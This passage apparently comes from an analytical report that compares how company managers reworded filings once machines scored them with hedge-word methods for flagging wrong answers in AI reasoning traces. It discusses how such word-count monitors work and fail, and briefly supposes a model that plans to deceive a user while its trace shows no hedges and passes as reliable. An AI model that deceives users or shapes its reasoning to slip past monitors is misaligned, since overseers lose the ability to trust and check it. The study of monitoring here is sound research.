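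A word's place on a learned list is often harder to explain. It is easy to see why "felony" is negative, but García and colleagues' method classified "think" as positive and "believe" as negative, though most people would put both on a list of hedges. They found that "believe" often appears in negative phrases such as "still believe", but this does not fully explain why the two words differ. A reviewer would struggle to justify an alarm raised because a model wrote "believe".

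### What this means for oversight

A fixed list is useful to someone overseeing an AI system because anyone can inspect it. Its count for a given trace does not depend on who runs it, the prompt, the earlier conversation or the purpose of the score, but the list misses context.

A language model reads words in context, but its score is harder to reproduce and check. The operator would at least have to record the model version and the full prompt, start each rating in a new conversation, and follow Cao and colleagues' advice not to reveal what the scores are for. Even then, the task itself may reveal their purpose to the model. The operator could also score the traces with a fixed word list, which such cues cannot affect. It would make sense for a person to read the traces where the two scores differ most.

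## How managers changed their wording once machines read their reports

Loughran and McDonald expected managers to avoid words that hurt their companies, but offered no evidence that managers were doing so. Cao, Jiang and colleagues looked for this change in American companies' reports from 2004 to 2016 in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (2020). They found that after the finance lists came out, the companies whose reports machines downloaded most often reduced their use of the listed words relative to other companies.

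Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, said publicly that he had been coached to avoid words and phrases that algorithms might pick up, because they could move his company's share price. Some investor relations departments reportedly run drafts through scoring software before publishing them.

### Gaming a published score

Computer scientists study this behavior as strategic classification. In their standard model, a decision-maker first publishes a rule that sorts people by measured features, as when a bank approves loans by credit score. People then decide whether to change their features. In *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026), a person with features x can present features x′ instead, at a cost c(x, x′), and picks the x′ that best balances outcome and cost. When the outcome is a yes or no, people manipulate their features as long as the cost is less than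 what they gain from a yes, according to *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020).

Suppose a fund buys shares only in companies whose annual reports contain at most 2% negative words. The purchase is worth $500,000 to a company's managers, and every 0.1 percentage points they cut costs them $100,000 in lawyers' time and legal risk:

| Company | Negative words in the honest draft | Cost of reaching 2% | Managers' response | What the fund reads |
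|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8% | none | leave the draft alone | 1.8% |
| B | 2.3% | $300,000 | rewrite | 2.0% |
| C | 2.8% | $800,000 | leave the draft alone | 2.8% |

The fund now buys shares in B, although only B's wording has improved. If the fund expects this, it can lower the limit to 1.5%. B would then have to spend $800,000 to qualify, so it gives up, while A spends $300,000 to get under the new limit. The fund again buys only A, but A has had to pay to show that it is as good as it already was. *The Role of Randomness and Noise* counts such spending by qualified people as a cost of the rule. Lowering the limit also works only if the fund knows what rewriting costs, which varies between companies.

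Keeping the rule secret may not help much either. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that people who don't know the rule will still try to game it. A manager can guess that "fraud" is on a list without seeing it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975.

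In Cao and colleagues' own model, which has no cutoff, managers choose how far to shift a report's tone, and a better tone raises the share price. The cost in reputation and lawsuits grows with the square of the shift, so doubling the shift quadruples the cost. All managers therefore improve their tone somewhat, and those who face higher costs improve it less. The researchers assume that traders don't fully correct for this, which is more plausible for a year or two than for a decade.

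### Estimating how many machines will read a report

Managers can't know who will download a report they are still writing, so Cao and colleagues estimated expected machine readership from past downloads. The SEC published logs of requests to its EDGAR database from January 2003 to June 2017, listing the requester's internet address, the time and the filing for each request. The researchers classified an address as a machine on any day when it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies, and they also counted requests labeled in the logs as coming from web crawlers. For each new report, they averaged the machine downloads that the company's reports from roughly the past year received in their first seven days, then took the natural logarithm of that average.

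By this measure, machines downloaded annual and quarterly reports about 361,000 times in 2003 and 165 million times in 2016, when they accounted for 78% of all downloads. Cao and colleagues list Campbell Soup, Tyson Foods, Cisco and Clorox among the companies with the most machine downloads in 2016. Those with the fewest included Georgia Power, QVC and Allstate Life Insurance, all subsidiaries of larger groups.

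Some checks suggest that the measure captures real machine reading. When Cao and colleagues matched the busiest addresses to large investors, five of the top ten were quantitative hedge funds, led by Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma. The first trade in the direction that proved profitable also came 13 to 22 seconds earlier when expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher.

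But the logs don't show what most of the machines were doing. The 20 investors with the most machine downloads made about 2.5 million between 2004 and 2016, equal to less than 2% of all machine downloads in 2016 alone. Much of the rest may have come from data vendors, researchers or search engines. And a program that downloads a report doesn't necessarily score its tone, or use the finance lists if it does.

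Companies with more expected machine downloads also filed reports that programs could process more easily, for instance with properly marked tables. A 2005 report by the restaurant chain Applebee's scored badly on ease of processing because it had unmarked tables and relied on more than ten external files. An increase of one standard deviation in machine downloads was associated with an increase of 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations in ease of processing, while other downloads, presumably by people, made no difference. These changes probably helped readers, and they affected the format without making the company look better than it was.

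### Wording before and after 2011

The full sample has 324,607 filings, of which 81,075 are annual reports and the rest quarterly ones. The regressions on wording use about 158,500 of them, since they leave out 2011 and filings without complete data on the company. Cao and colleagues estimated an equation of this form:

share of listed words = b₁ × (machine downloads × after 2011) + b₂ × machine downloads + controls + year effects + company effects

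The coefficient b₂ measures how wording varied with machine downloads before the finance lists were published, and b₁ measures how much that relationship changed afterwards. This difference-in-differences design compares the change at companies with many expected machine readers to the change at companies with few. The year effects remove anything that altered all companies' wording equally, and the company effects remove each company's lasting habits.

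The table gives b₁ as the change, in percentage points, that goes with one standard deviation more machine downloads:

| Word list | Average share of words | Change after 2011 | Change relative to the average | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (finance) | 1.63% | −0.09 | −5% | −4.99 |
| Litigious | 0.97% | −0.10 | −10% | −6.02 |
| Uncertainty | 1.43% | −0.04 | −3% | −3.49 |
| Weak modal | 0.52% | −0.06 | −12% | −8.86 |
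| Strong modal | 0.30% | −0.01 | −4% | −4.39 |
| Negative (Harvard) | 4.04% | +0.05 | +1% | 2.65 |

When Cao and colleagues used industry effects instead of company effects, the fall in finance-negative words was slightly larger, at 0.11 points. A fall of 0.09 to 0.11 points is 18 to 22 words in a 20,000-word report. Harvard negative words did not fall in either version. Cao and colleagues suggest that managers may have replaced words on the finance list with synonyms from the Harvard list.

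The results for uncertainty words are the most relevant to anyone who counts hedges. The uncertainty list includes all the weak modals, such as "could", "might" and "possibly". Weak modals fell by 0.06 points and the whole list by only 0.04, so weak modals account for the entire fall, and the list's other words must have become slightly more common. Weak modals are easy to delete because the sentence around them usually still makes sense. A company that depends on estimates and contingencies can't as easily stop mentioning them.

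However, a one-standard-deviation increase in machine downloads means nearly six times as many downloads, because the measure is a logarithm. Most of that variation comes from the growth of machine traffic over the years, which the year effects remove. The year and a company's basic characteristics together explain 92% of the variation in machine downloads. If a company's downloads were one standard deviation above what those factors predict, its report would have only about five fewer negative words in 20,000. The regression only gives an average, so some companies could still have deliberately rewritten their reports much more extensively.

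### The words companies dropped

Cao and colleagues also looked for the words that companies avoided most. They took the words that are negative on the finance list but absent from the Harvard list, and compared how often the average filing used them in 2004–2010 and in 2012–2016. The ten words with the largest drops were "restructuring", "termination", "restatement", "declined", "correction", "misstatement", "terminated", "late", "alleged" and "omitted". Each appeared 0.15 to 0.35 fewer times per filing. In percentage terms, "restatement" fell the most, followed by "declined" and "misstatement", and the ten largest drops ranged from 10% to 35%.

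These figures cover all filings, so they don't show that machine readership caused the drops. The drops are also small, and the ten largest total at most three and a half words per filing. The comparison excludes "loss" and other frequent words that appear on both lists, so it can't show whether managers also cut those.

"Declined" is probably the clearest example of a word managers may have avoided on purpose, since they can write "decreased" instead. "Restatement" is harder to replace, so if it became less common, companies may have restated their accounts less often.

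### Did the lists cause the change?

Cao and colleagues' main evidence for causation is the timing. They compared the third of filings expected to get the most machine downloads each year with the third expected to get the fewest. Until 2011, the gap between finance-negative and Harvard-negative wording followed much the same trend in both groups. After that, it fell in the heavily downloaded group relative to the other. If heavily downloaded companies had been following a different trend all along, the groups should have diverged earlier.

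Loughran and McDonald's paper had been online since 2009, so managers could have responded to it two years before the journal published it. Few people seem to have noticed it at first, as other papers cited it only ten times before 2011 and 243 times by 2013. A gradual response after 2011 is consistent with this. But Cao and colleagues argue that the publication date was close to random because journals take an unpredictable time to print a paper. This argument is weaker if the lists were already available.

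Some of the avoidance began before the lists were well known. Controlling for company effects, more machine downloads were already associated with fewer finance-negative words before 2011 (t = −3.72), though much more weakly than later. For weak modal words, the earlier relationship was about 60% as large as the additional change after 2011 (t = −10.05). Managers may have been cutting "could" and "might" for other reasons, or because they already suspected that software was counting such words.

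The comparison with the Harvard list is less convincing because better news could also explain why the finance score fell after 2011 while the Harvard score barely moved. Cao and colleagues treat the Harvard list as a measure of how human readers perceive a report, so they take a fall in only the finance-negative words as a sign that managers are writing for machines. But most of the Harvard list's matches in 10-Ks are neutral words like "tax". If heavily downloaded companies had better news, they would write less about losses and impairments but just as much about taxes, which would lower the finance score and leave the Harvard score almost unchanged.

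Cao and colleagues partly address the possibility that managers had better news to report by controlling for profitability, sales growth and share returns. They also added indicators for three kinds of bad news (forced departures of chief executives, restatements and restructurings), and the results held. This makes better news a less likely explanation, but the indicators don't cover lawsuits, plant closures or failed products. Cao and colleagues expected managers to avoid litigious words because investors reacted badly to them, but Loughran and McDonald had found no significant relationship between those words and returns. Fewer lawsuits after the financial crisis could explain the fall in litigious words better than managers' fear of machines counting them.

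Companies whose reports are heavily downloaded also tend to be larger than others, with more actively traded shares. The main regressions control for size, but only on the assumption that size affected wording in the same way before and after 2011. If large companies' lawyers changed their drafting habits after the financial crisis, the change could appear in the results as an effect of machine readers. The regressions also treat the effect of downloads by people as constant, so the results can't rule out that attention in general, rather than machine reading, changed the wording.

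Report length is another possible confounder, because all these scores are shares of total words. An average report of 20,000 words has about 325 finance-negative words, and adding 1,200 neutral words would lower its score by 0.09 points without removing any negative ones. Cao and colleagues cite research showing that 10-Ks became five times longer between 2005 and 2017. The year effects remove the average growth, but the main regressions don't control for length, so faster growth in heavily downloaded reports would look like avoidance. Length can't be the whole explanation, since the raw counts of the most-avoided words also fell.

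The best evidence that the avoidance was deliberate is that companies' responses varied with what they had to gain or lose. Companies about to raise a lot of outside money have more reason to sound positive, and their response was about a third stronger than other companies'. In the industries with the highest risk of lawsuits, where softening bad news is more dangerous, the response was 40% weaker. Both differences fit the theory of strategic classification, and it is hard to see why longer reports would produce them. The lawsuit result is statistically stronger (p = 0.027) than the fundraising result (p = 0.071), but both p-values come from one-sided tests, which are easier to pass than two-sided ones.

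Some managers probably rewrote their reports because of machine readers, but the size of the effect is uncertain. A replication that allowed the influence of company size and human downloads to change after 2011 would resolve much of that uncertainty.

### Changed wording and changed facts

An investor would mind a lower score only if the company's situation had stayed the same, which the theory usually assumes. In *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024), people change their features while their true qualifications, such as whether they will repay a loan, stay the same. The paper's examples show that it can be hard to judge whether qualifications have changed. One applicant gets extra credit cards to raise a credit score, which does nothing for the applicant's finances. Another changes jobs to earn more and may become more likely to repay.

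To tell milder wording from better news in a company report, researchers need a record of the facts that managers didn't write. Cao and colleagues' control for restatements meets this need for one kind of event. A stricter test would include only companies that restated their accounts and check whether those with heavily downloaded reports described the restatement in milder words. A researcher could do the same with falls in revenue, which the accounts record exactly, by counting how often managers wrote "declined" and how often they wrote "decreased".

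If managers change only the wording, the score should also become worse at predicting what happens next. Cao and colleagues found that finance-negative words predicted returns less well after 2011, but they caution that signals often weaken once researchers publish them, because investors start trading on them. García and colleagues found that prices reacted less to 10-Ks in later years, which would also make any such score less predictive.

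### Voices and the BERT language model

Investors have also used software since about 2008 to analyze how executives sound. Cao and colleagues used a program to rate how positive and how excited managers' voices were in recordings of 43,462 earnings calls by 3,290 companies from 2010 to 2016. At companies with one standard deviation more machine downloads, managers sounded 0.28 standard deviations more positive. The relationship with excitement was much weaker. Controlling for how far earnings had beaten forecasts hardly changed either result.

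The voice results have no before-and-after comparison, so they are weaker evidence than the results on wording. Companies that attract a lot of machine downloads might hire more polished speakers for other reasons. A voice score would also be harder for a manager to target than a word list because there is no published list of tones to avoid, although some executives do take voice coaching.

The version that Cao and colleagues published in 2023 adds a second event, the release of Google's language model BERT in 2018. BERT takes account of word order and context, so a manager can't fool it just by swapping listed words. The download logs had ended by then, so the researchers measured machine readership in two other ways, by the share of a company owned by investment firms that had advertised AI jobs and by the supply of people with computing degrees in the states where its investors were based.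 They used a version of BERT trained on financial text to count negative sentences in the section where managers discuss results. From 2016 to 2019, the share of negative sentences fell more at companies with higher machine readership, whether measured by AI job advertising (t = −2.13) or by computing degrees (t = −3.61).

A different event and different measures of readership support the same conclusion, which is encouraging. But with 2018 left out, the study covers only one year after the release. The finance version of BERT dates from 2020, so managers writing in 2019 couldn't have tested their drafts on it. They may have been writing more positively in general, which any competent method of measuring tone would detect.

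### Reports written for and with language models

Since 2022, managers have been able to ask a chatbot how a draft will come across or have it write one. *Writing MD&A for Robots* (Ervine, 2025) describes a study in which Keren Bar-Hava of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem had ChatGPT and Gemini score 80 management discussion sections from 20 large American companies. One score, from 0 to 5, rated how far a text seemed designed for machine readers, based on features such as keywords, structured formatting and an impersonal tone. This score rose steadily from 2021 to 2024. A second score, for signs of manipulation, was higher for companies in financial difficulty.

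The second result is partly built into the score, because one of the signs it counts is upbeat language despite poor finances, which a healthy company can't show. The sample is also small, and the two chatbots' close agreement may reflect similar training as much as accuracy. Even so, Ervine suggests to the lawyers who read her site that companies may want to consider how their own reports would score on both measures. Companies would then be writing for a tool meant to detect manipulation.

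In *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure*, Irons (2025) ran two commercial AI detectors on transcripts of earnings calls. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in early 2023, AI-like text became significantly more common in managers' prepared remarks, but not in their answers to analysts' questions. AI detectors make mistakes, but if they had started to flag ordinary business English, or if managers had simply picked up a chatbot's style, the answers should have changed too.

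The AI-like text was more positive than the rest and expressed less uncertainty. Its tone was less strongly associated with share returns. Irons concludes that such text may weaken investors' response to the information in it. Investors may discount wording they suspect a machine chose, or the wording may carry less information about what managers think. Smaller and younger companies used more AI-like text, so differences between companies could also explain part of the result.

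A manager who uses a chatbot to tidy a draft may lower its uncertainty score without knowing that the score exists. The theory of strategic classification doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that people change their features on purpose. Such unintended changes are closer than deliberate ones to what training can do to a model's reasoning.

### Saying less

Managers can also adapt by staying silent. Unlike 10-Ks, companies' forecasts of their own earnings are voluntary. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* examined these forecasts from 2021 through 2023, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It compared companies followed by at least one analyst with technical training, who would be more likely to use the new tools, with companies that had no such analyst. Before the release, the two groups' forecasting rates did not differ in trend.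 Afterwards, companies with a technically trained analyst issued fewer forecasts relative to the other group, a drop equal to 19.8% of the average rate.

The study proposes an explanation based on missed and invented forecasts rather than negative words. Human readers sometimes overlook a forecast, so they can't be sure whether a company has withheld one. In the study's model, AI tools rarely overlook a forecast but sometimes invent one that the company never made. This makes silence more attractive to a company with bad news for two reasons. A tool may attribute a respectable forecast to the company if it stays silent, and investors discount a mediocre forecast that it does publish because it might be invented.

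To check the premise, the researchers asked ChatGPT about companies' forecasts 10,000 times. It often reported nonexistent forecasts or missed real ones, and these errors were more likely for companies that had withheld information. Two other results fit the model. The drop in forecasts was larger at companies with foreign operations, which are more complicated and so easier to get wrong, and analysts reacted less to the remaining forecasts.

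However, analysts' training is only a rough measure of how much they use AI. Those with technical degrees probably follow technology companies more than others do, and 2023 was an unusually hard year for those companies to forecast, partly because of AI. The researchers acknowledge that changes in business risk could have made managers more reluctant to issue forecasts. They also found no net increase in the information in share prices, even though investors processed the published forecasts faster.

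A word list can't detect when managers adapt by leaving material out. If a company drops a gloomy outlook section from its report, its uncertainty score may even improve. To notice the omission, an investor has to know what the company used to publish or what similar companies still publish.

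## Hedging words as a signal of wrong answers in AI reasoning

A lack of hedges is better evidence in AI reasoning traces than in company reports, where it may only show that managers left out the bad news. In April 2026, Pandey and colleagues published SELFDOUBT, a method that compares how often a model expresses doubt with how often it checks its work. They tested seven models on about 800 multiple-choice questions, which gave 5,455 usable answers. When a trace had no hedge markers, the answer was right 96.1% of the time.

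### How SELFDOUBT builds its lists

Loughran and McDonald chose their words by going through company filings, whereas Pandey and colleagues began with lists from four language models. They prompted each model five times to list 50 single words that speakers use when they are unsure, and then 50 that speakers use when they test an answer they have already given. They kept a word if at least three models each listed it in at least three of their five attempts, which left 41 hedge words and 48 verify words.

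A program then filtered the words by meaning. It averaged the embeddings of all the words in a group, dropped any word too far from that average, and repeated this up to six times. The filter kept all the hedge words but removed noisy verify words such as "hmm". The ten words closest to each group's average became the seeds. The hedge seeds include "possibly", "maybe", "probably" and "reportedly", and the verify seeds include "check", "reassess" and "prove".

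The last step adapts the lists to each model, because a model solving an equation rarely writes "reportedly". The program takes 90 of the model's traces and collects every phrase of one to three words that appears in at least nine of them. It adds a phrase to the model's hedge list if the phrase's embedding is clearly closer to the hedge seeds than to the verify seeds, adds it to the verify list if the reverse is true, and otherwise discards it. Nobody has to mark which traces led to right answers.

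Pandey and colleagues used their own judgment to set the cutoff for "clearly closer", although they describe this method as needing no manual curation. They chose a separate cutoff for each model, looking for values that kept sensible markers and excluded subject-specific vocabulary. When they raised or lowered all the cutoffs by up to half, the AUROC of the word-based score varied by 0.126, which is a lot on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

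Adapting the lists improved the word-based score for at least some models. On one benchmark, the score's AUROC for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.834 with the adapted lists and 0.700 with only the seed words. The lists also seem to reflect a model's habits more than the subject of the questions. When Pandey and colleagues built the lists from traces on a different benchmark, the AUROC of the full method fell by less than 0.01 for six of the seven models.

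### The hedge-to-verify ratio

The score is the number of hedge markers in a trace divided by the number of verify markers plus one:

hedge-to-verify ratio = h / (v + 1)

The ratio is the number of hedges divided by one plus the number of verify markers. Adding one avoids division by zero when a trace has no verify markers. A higher ratio means more unresolved doubt. Suppose a model writes, "Possibly the train arrives at 9:40. Let me check: 8:15 plus 85 minutes is 9:40. The next bus probably leaves at 10:00, so the answer is B." If "possibly" and "probably" are on the hedge list and "let me check" is on the verify list, the ratio is 2 / (1 + 1) = 1. It would be 2 without the check and 0.4 with three more checks.

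In this example, the model checks the train but not the bus, yet that one check halves the weight of both hedges. A check that uncovers a mistake lowers the ratio as much as one that confirms the answer. If a trace has no hedges, the ratio is zero whether the model checked everything or nothing.

Unlike the finance scores, the ratio does not adjust for length, so a long trace has more chances to include a hedge. Models tend to write more when a question is hard for them, which may explain some of the ratio's success. But trace length alone had an AUROC of 0.696, compared with 0.751 for the ratio, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

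SELFDOUBT combines the ratio with the model's stated confidence, a percentage the model is prompted to give with its answer. The method converts both numbers to standard deviations from the model's average, reverses the sign of the ratio's value, and adds the two. If a trace's ratio is one standard deviation below average and its stated confidence is half a standard deviation below, the score would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. That is above the default cutoff of zero, so the system would accept the answer.

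### Results on three benchmarks

The questions came from GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (academic subjects, with ten options per question) and BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks). Four models supplied full traces and three supplied thought summaries. Of the 5,455 traces and summaries, 1,384 (25.4%) had no hedge markers, and 1,330 of those led to the right answer.

Pandey and colleagues reread the 54 failures and concluded that only eight were clear mistakes by the model. They attributed 30 to faulty answer keys or grading, for example when a program rejected "false" because the key said "False", and 16 to ambiguous questions. Counting only the eight clear mistakes as errors would raise the accuracy of traces without hedges from 96.1% to 99.4%. However, one person did the audit and looked only at these 54 cases. Faulty keys probably also affected traces with hedges, so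 the 96.1% is safer to use than the 99.4%, which is not comparable with the models' unaudited accuracy.

Even that figure mixes models with very different habits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast supplied 60% of the texts without hedges but only 29% of all texts. If these two models are also more accurate than the others, part of their advantage shows up as an advantage of not hedging. The AUROC figures avoid this problem because Pandey and colleagues calculated them separately for each model on each benchmark and then averaged the 21 results:

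| Method | Answers generated per question | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio plus stated confidence (SELFDOUBT) | 1 | 0.790 |
| Trace length plus stated confidence | 1 | 0.775 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 1 | 0.751 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.745 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.741 |
| Trace length | 1 | 0.696 |

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning. SELFDOUBT had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 17 of the 21 comparisons (p = 0.001), using about a tenth of the compute. The ratio alone, which only requires counting words, did about as well as semantic entropy.

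But the ratio did about as well as asking the model how confident it was. SELFDOUBT was not significantly better than trace length plus stated confidence, which needs no word list. It beat that combination on full traces but lost to it on six of the nine tests with summaries. Anyone who can see only summaries may therefore do as well by measuring their length.

Pandey and colleagues also tried the method as a filter. The system accepted every answer whose trace had no hedges, scored the rest, and withheld those below the cutoff. It accepted 71% of the answers, and 89.7% of those were right, compared with about 80.5% of all answers. These figures imply that about 58% of the withheld answers were also right. A hospital using this filter would send many correct answers to a doctor for review, and about one in ten of the accepted answers would still be wrong.

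The method failed on Gemini 2.5 Flash because only seven of the model's 775 summaries had no hedge markers, too few for the rule to be useful. Only four of those seven answers were marked right, but the audit traced the other three to problems with grading or the answer key, so the result doesn't show that Gemini is often wrong when it doesn't hedge. Pandey and colleagues switched the rule off for Gemini and suggest that its summaries contain too little material. But a short summary should have fewer hedges than a full trace. Gemini had the loosest cutoff for hedge phrases of any model, so its list may have included phrases that express little doubt.

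### Which words go with errors

The multiple-choice format may help the method, because a model can compare its result with the options. Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025), in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, had already tested hedging on questions without options. They collected traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 4,428 mathematics problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark and 2,088 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many specialist subjects. The models solved about 70% of the mathematics problems and about 9% of the exam questions.

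The measure of hedging was the share of sentences in each trace that contained at least one hedge from a list based on linguists' studies of human writing. Traces with more hedging tended to be less accurate, but the relationship was weak. On the mathematics problems, the correlation between hedging and accuracy was −0.24 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.14 for Claude. On the exam it was −0.10 and −0.04, and the last figure was not statistically significant. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation in whether answers were right.

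The word list may be part of the problem. It includes "would", "should", "quite" and "relatively", so it counts the "relatively" in "relatively prime" as a hedge, even though the phrase is a mathematical term for numbers with no common factor other than 1. This is the same kind of domain mismatch as "tax" and "liability" in company reports.

The researchers got better results when they selected words based on whether the answers were correct, much as García and colleagues had selected words based on share prices. They took every word that appeared in at least 300 traces for each model and benchmark, and compared the accuracy of traces containing the word with the average accuracy. Traces with "guess" were on average 0.67 times as accurate as the average trace. The figure was 0.70 for "stuck", 0.72 for "hard", 0.77 for "probably" and 0.91 for "could". DeepSeek-R1 solved 72.5% of the mathematics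 problems overall, but about 30% when its trace contained "guess".

The word most strongly associated with errors was "complexity", at 0.59, and the top 25 also include "positions", "combination" and "four". These words look more like signs of a particular topic than of doubt. Both models did worst on discrete mathematics, which includes many problems about arranging and combining things. A monitor that counts "combination" may be detecting a hard topic, just as the Harvard list detected mining companies by counting "mine".

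Vanhoyweghen and colleagues then tested a very simple rule on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The rule predicts that an answer is wrong if its trace contains any of the five words most strongly associated with errors. On mathematics, it caught 317 of 517 wrong answers (61%) and wrongly flagged 160 of 517 right ones (31%). On the exam, it caught 46 of 70 wrong answers and wrongly flagged 31 of 70 right ones. These figures probably make the rule look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers appear to have chosen the words using all the answers, including those in the test.

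Errors on the mathematics problems would be less common in ordinary use than in this balanced test. If 29% of answers were wrong, about 45% of the flagged answers would be wrong. The flags could help a person decide which answers to check first, but the rule would miss almost four in ten errors.

No word reliably indicated a right answer. Only "so" was associated with higher accuracy for both models on both benchmarks, and the researchers attributed that to chance. This is compatible with SELFDOUBT's main result, which depends on the absence of hedges, not the presence of confident words.

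The very low accuracy on the exam also shows why the 96.1% may not apply elsewhere. In the SELFDOUBT test, about 30% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones came without hedges. If those rates held for a model that got 9% of questions right, about 37% of its answers without hedges would be right. A developer therefore has to remeasure the accuracy of traces without hedges for each new kind of question.

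### Hesitation as a request for help

A program can also act on hedges while a model is still reasoning. In *TrigReason* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a small model does most of the reasoning, and a larger one takes over briefly when the small model seems stuck. One of the signals for this uses a list of hesitation words and phrases. If three steps in a row each contain at least one of them, the larger model writes the next step, and then the small model continues.

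To build the list, the researchers collected 960 traces that two small models had written on problems from AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition. A larger model picked out steps where the reasoning had stalled, and a program found the most frequent phrases in those steps. The researchers then kept the phrases that consistently expressed hesitation in context, which is close to the advice from finance to read words in passages before listing them. The final list includes "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "not sure" and "I think I made a mistake".

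The hesitation signal applied to only 4.7% of steps, but adding it raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 23.3% to 29.6%, or about two more of the competition's 30 problems. It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the word list, because calling the larger model at random for the same number of steps might also have helped. The researchers also tested the signal on the same problems that had supplied the words, which tends to make a list look better than it is.

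Zhao and colleagues found that small models also make mistakes without hesitating. Of 93 traces with clear errors, 88 contained a step in which the model had assigned very high probability to nearly every token. In one case, a model made no mistakes over a long calculation, then wrote 1,400,000 instead of 14,000,000. They interpret such steps as a sign that the model is completing a familiar pattern instead of reasoning. The count of 88 is weak evidence, because 38% of all steps were this confident, and a long trace would usually contain at least one by chance. Still, a list of hesitation words can't detect such errors, so they needed a separate signal based on token probabilities.

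Researchers also disagree about what counts as a hedge. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) classes "perhaps" and "might" as hedging but "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" as thinking. Zhao and colleagues treat all five as hesitation. Two studies could therefore report different hedging rates for the same trace, so a rate means little unless the study gives its word list.

### Hedges in answers and explanations

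Most users read only the final answer, where hedges are a much weaker signal of error. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five models with public weights and classified the wording of the answers by hand. About 75% of the wrong answers contained no hedge, and hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.56).

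They also asked each question with essential information left out, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" without the chief's name. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time, and otherwise mostly answered as if the question were complete. The models hedged in 27% of their wrong answers to these incomplete questions and 22% of their wrong answers to complete ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The setup probably discouraged hedging, because the instructions asked for concise answers and the researchers set the models to reason as little as possible. But many real products also ask for short answers.

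*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found that when models used hedging words in their answers, those words helped predict whether the answers were right. When a Qwen model answered from its own knowledge, it was right 80% of the time if it wrote something like "I am confident", 42% if it wrote "likely", and 28% if it wrote "not sure". But 67% of its answers had no such wording, and only 59% of those were right. A Llama model showed the same pattern, with 61% accuracy when it used no hedge or confidence words. So the absence of hedges in these short texts doesn't indicate a right answer, because a model may not mention its doubts.

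Short explanations may be more useful than bare answers for spotting errors. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had four models label what teachers said in mathematics lessons and briefly justify each label. They scored the justifications for 30,300 labels with LIWC, a general-purpose dictionary from psychology. Justifications of wrong labels were five times more likely to rely on words such as "might" and "could". A general dictionary can evidently work when its words keep their everyday meaning, as "might" usually does in an explanation.

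These comparisons are between answers, so they don't show that a model that hedges more is worse. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) trained a small DeepSeek model to find the best explanation for a set of facts, rewarding it for right answers and for reasoning from the evidence. Its accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points on 11 new tasks, while its score for expressing uncertainty rose from 0.87 to 1.37. Another AI model assigned that score, so it isn't a word count.

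### What a hedge says about a trace

It would be easy to read the 96.1% result backwards and treat every trace with a hedge as suspect. Pandey and colleagues report that their filter improved accuracy by 9.2 percentage points to 89.7%, which is how one gets an overall accuracy of 80.5%. About 1,064 of the 5,455 answers must therefore have been wrong, and the other figures follow from that:

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
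|---|---|---|---|
| At least one hedge marker | 1,010 | 3,061 | 4,071 |
| No hedge marker | 54 | 1,330 | 1,384 |
| Total | 1,064 | 4,391 | 5,455 |

A monitor that flags every trace containing a hedge would catch about 95% of the wrong answers, but it would also flag about 70% of the right ones. An answer picked at random has a 19.5% chance of being wrong. That chance rises only to 24.8% if the trace contains a hedge, but falls to 3.9% if it doesn't. Almost all the useful information comes from the absence of hedges, so the method is better suited to approving answers than to flagging wrong ones.

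Such alarms would be almost useless for rare events. Suppose that one trace in 1,000 contains misconduct, and that hedges appear in 95% of those traces and 70% of the others. These rates come from the test on wrong answers, and nobody has measured them for misconduct. Out of a million traces, the monitor would correctly flag about 950 and wrongly flag about 699,000. Only about 0.14% of its flags would be right, compared with 0.1% of traces picked at random. With the rates of the five-word rule on mathematics problems, about 0.2% would be right. For half its flags to be right, a monitor that caught 95% of cases could flag only about one in 1,000 of the traces without misconduct.

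The real figures for misconduct could be better or worse. A model that plans to deceive a user may have no doubt about the facts, so its trace could contain no hedges and look reliable. The studies of hedging graded answers as right or wrong and did not test whether hedges reveal deception. Most of the evidence for trusting traces without hedges also comes from multiple-choice questions, and the link between hedging and accuracy was weaker on open-ended ones. Similarly, the finance uncertainty list predicted volatility, but a simple count of its words was not significantly related to accusations of fraud. To find out whether any word list can detect misconduct, researchers would need traces from cases where the model's actions already show whether misconduct took place.

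## Why the same word carries different evidence across models and contexts

Zhao and colleagues include "wait" in their list of hesitation words, but Kou and colleagues point out that the published SELFDOUBT lists omit it. Either choice is defensible, because what "wait" indicates depends on the sentence it appears in, where it falls in the trace, and how the model was trained.

### Matches that revise nothing

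Industry words like "mine" and "cancer" distorted scores in company reports, but some of the most ambiguous words in reasoning traces are ordinary connectives. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) gives the example "x is positive but less than 1", where "but" joins two conditions and doesn't signal a revision. "Alternatively" may introduce a second way to derive the same result. Word lists also miss some revisions, because a model can write that a result violates a constraint and then derive the solution again without using any word from a typical list.

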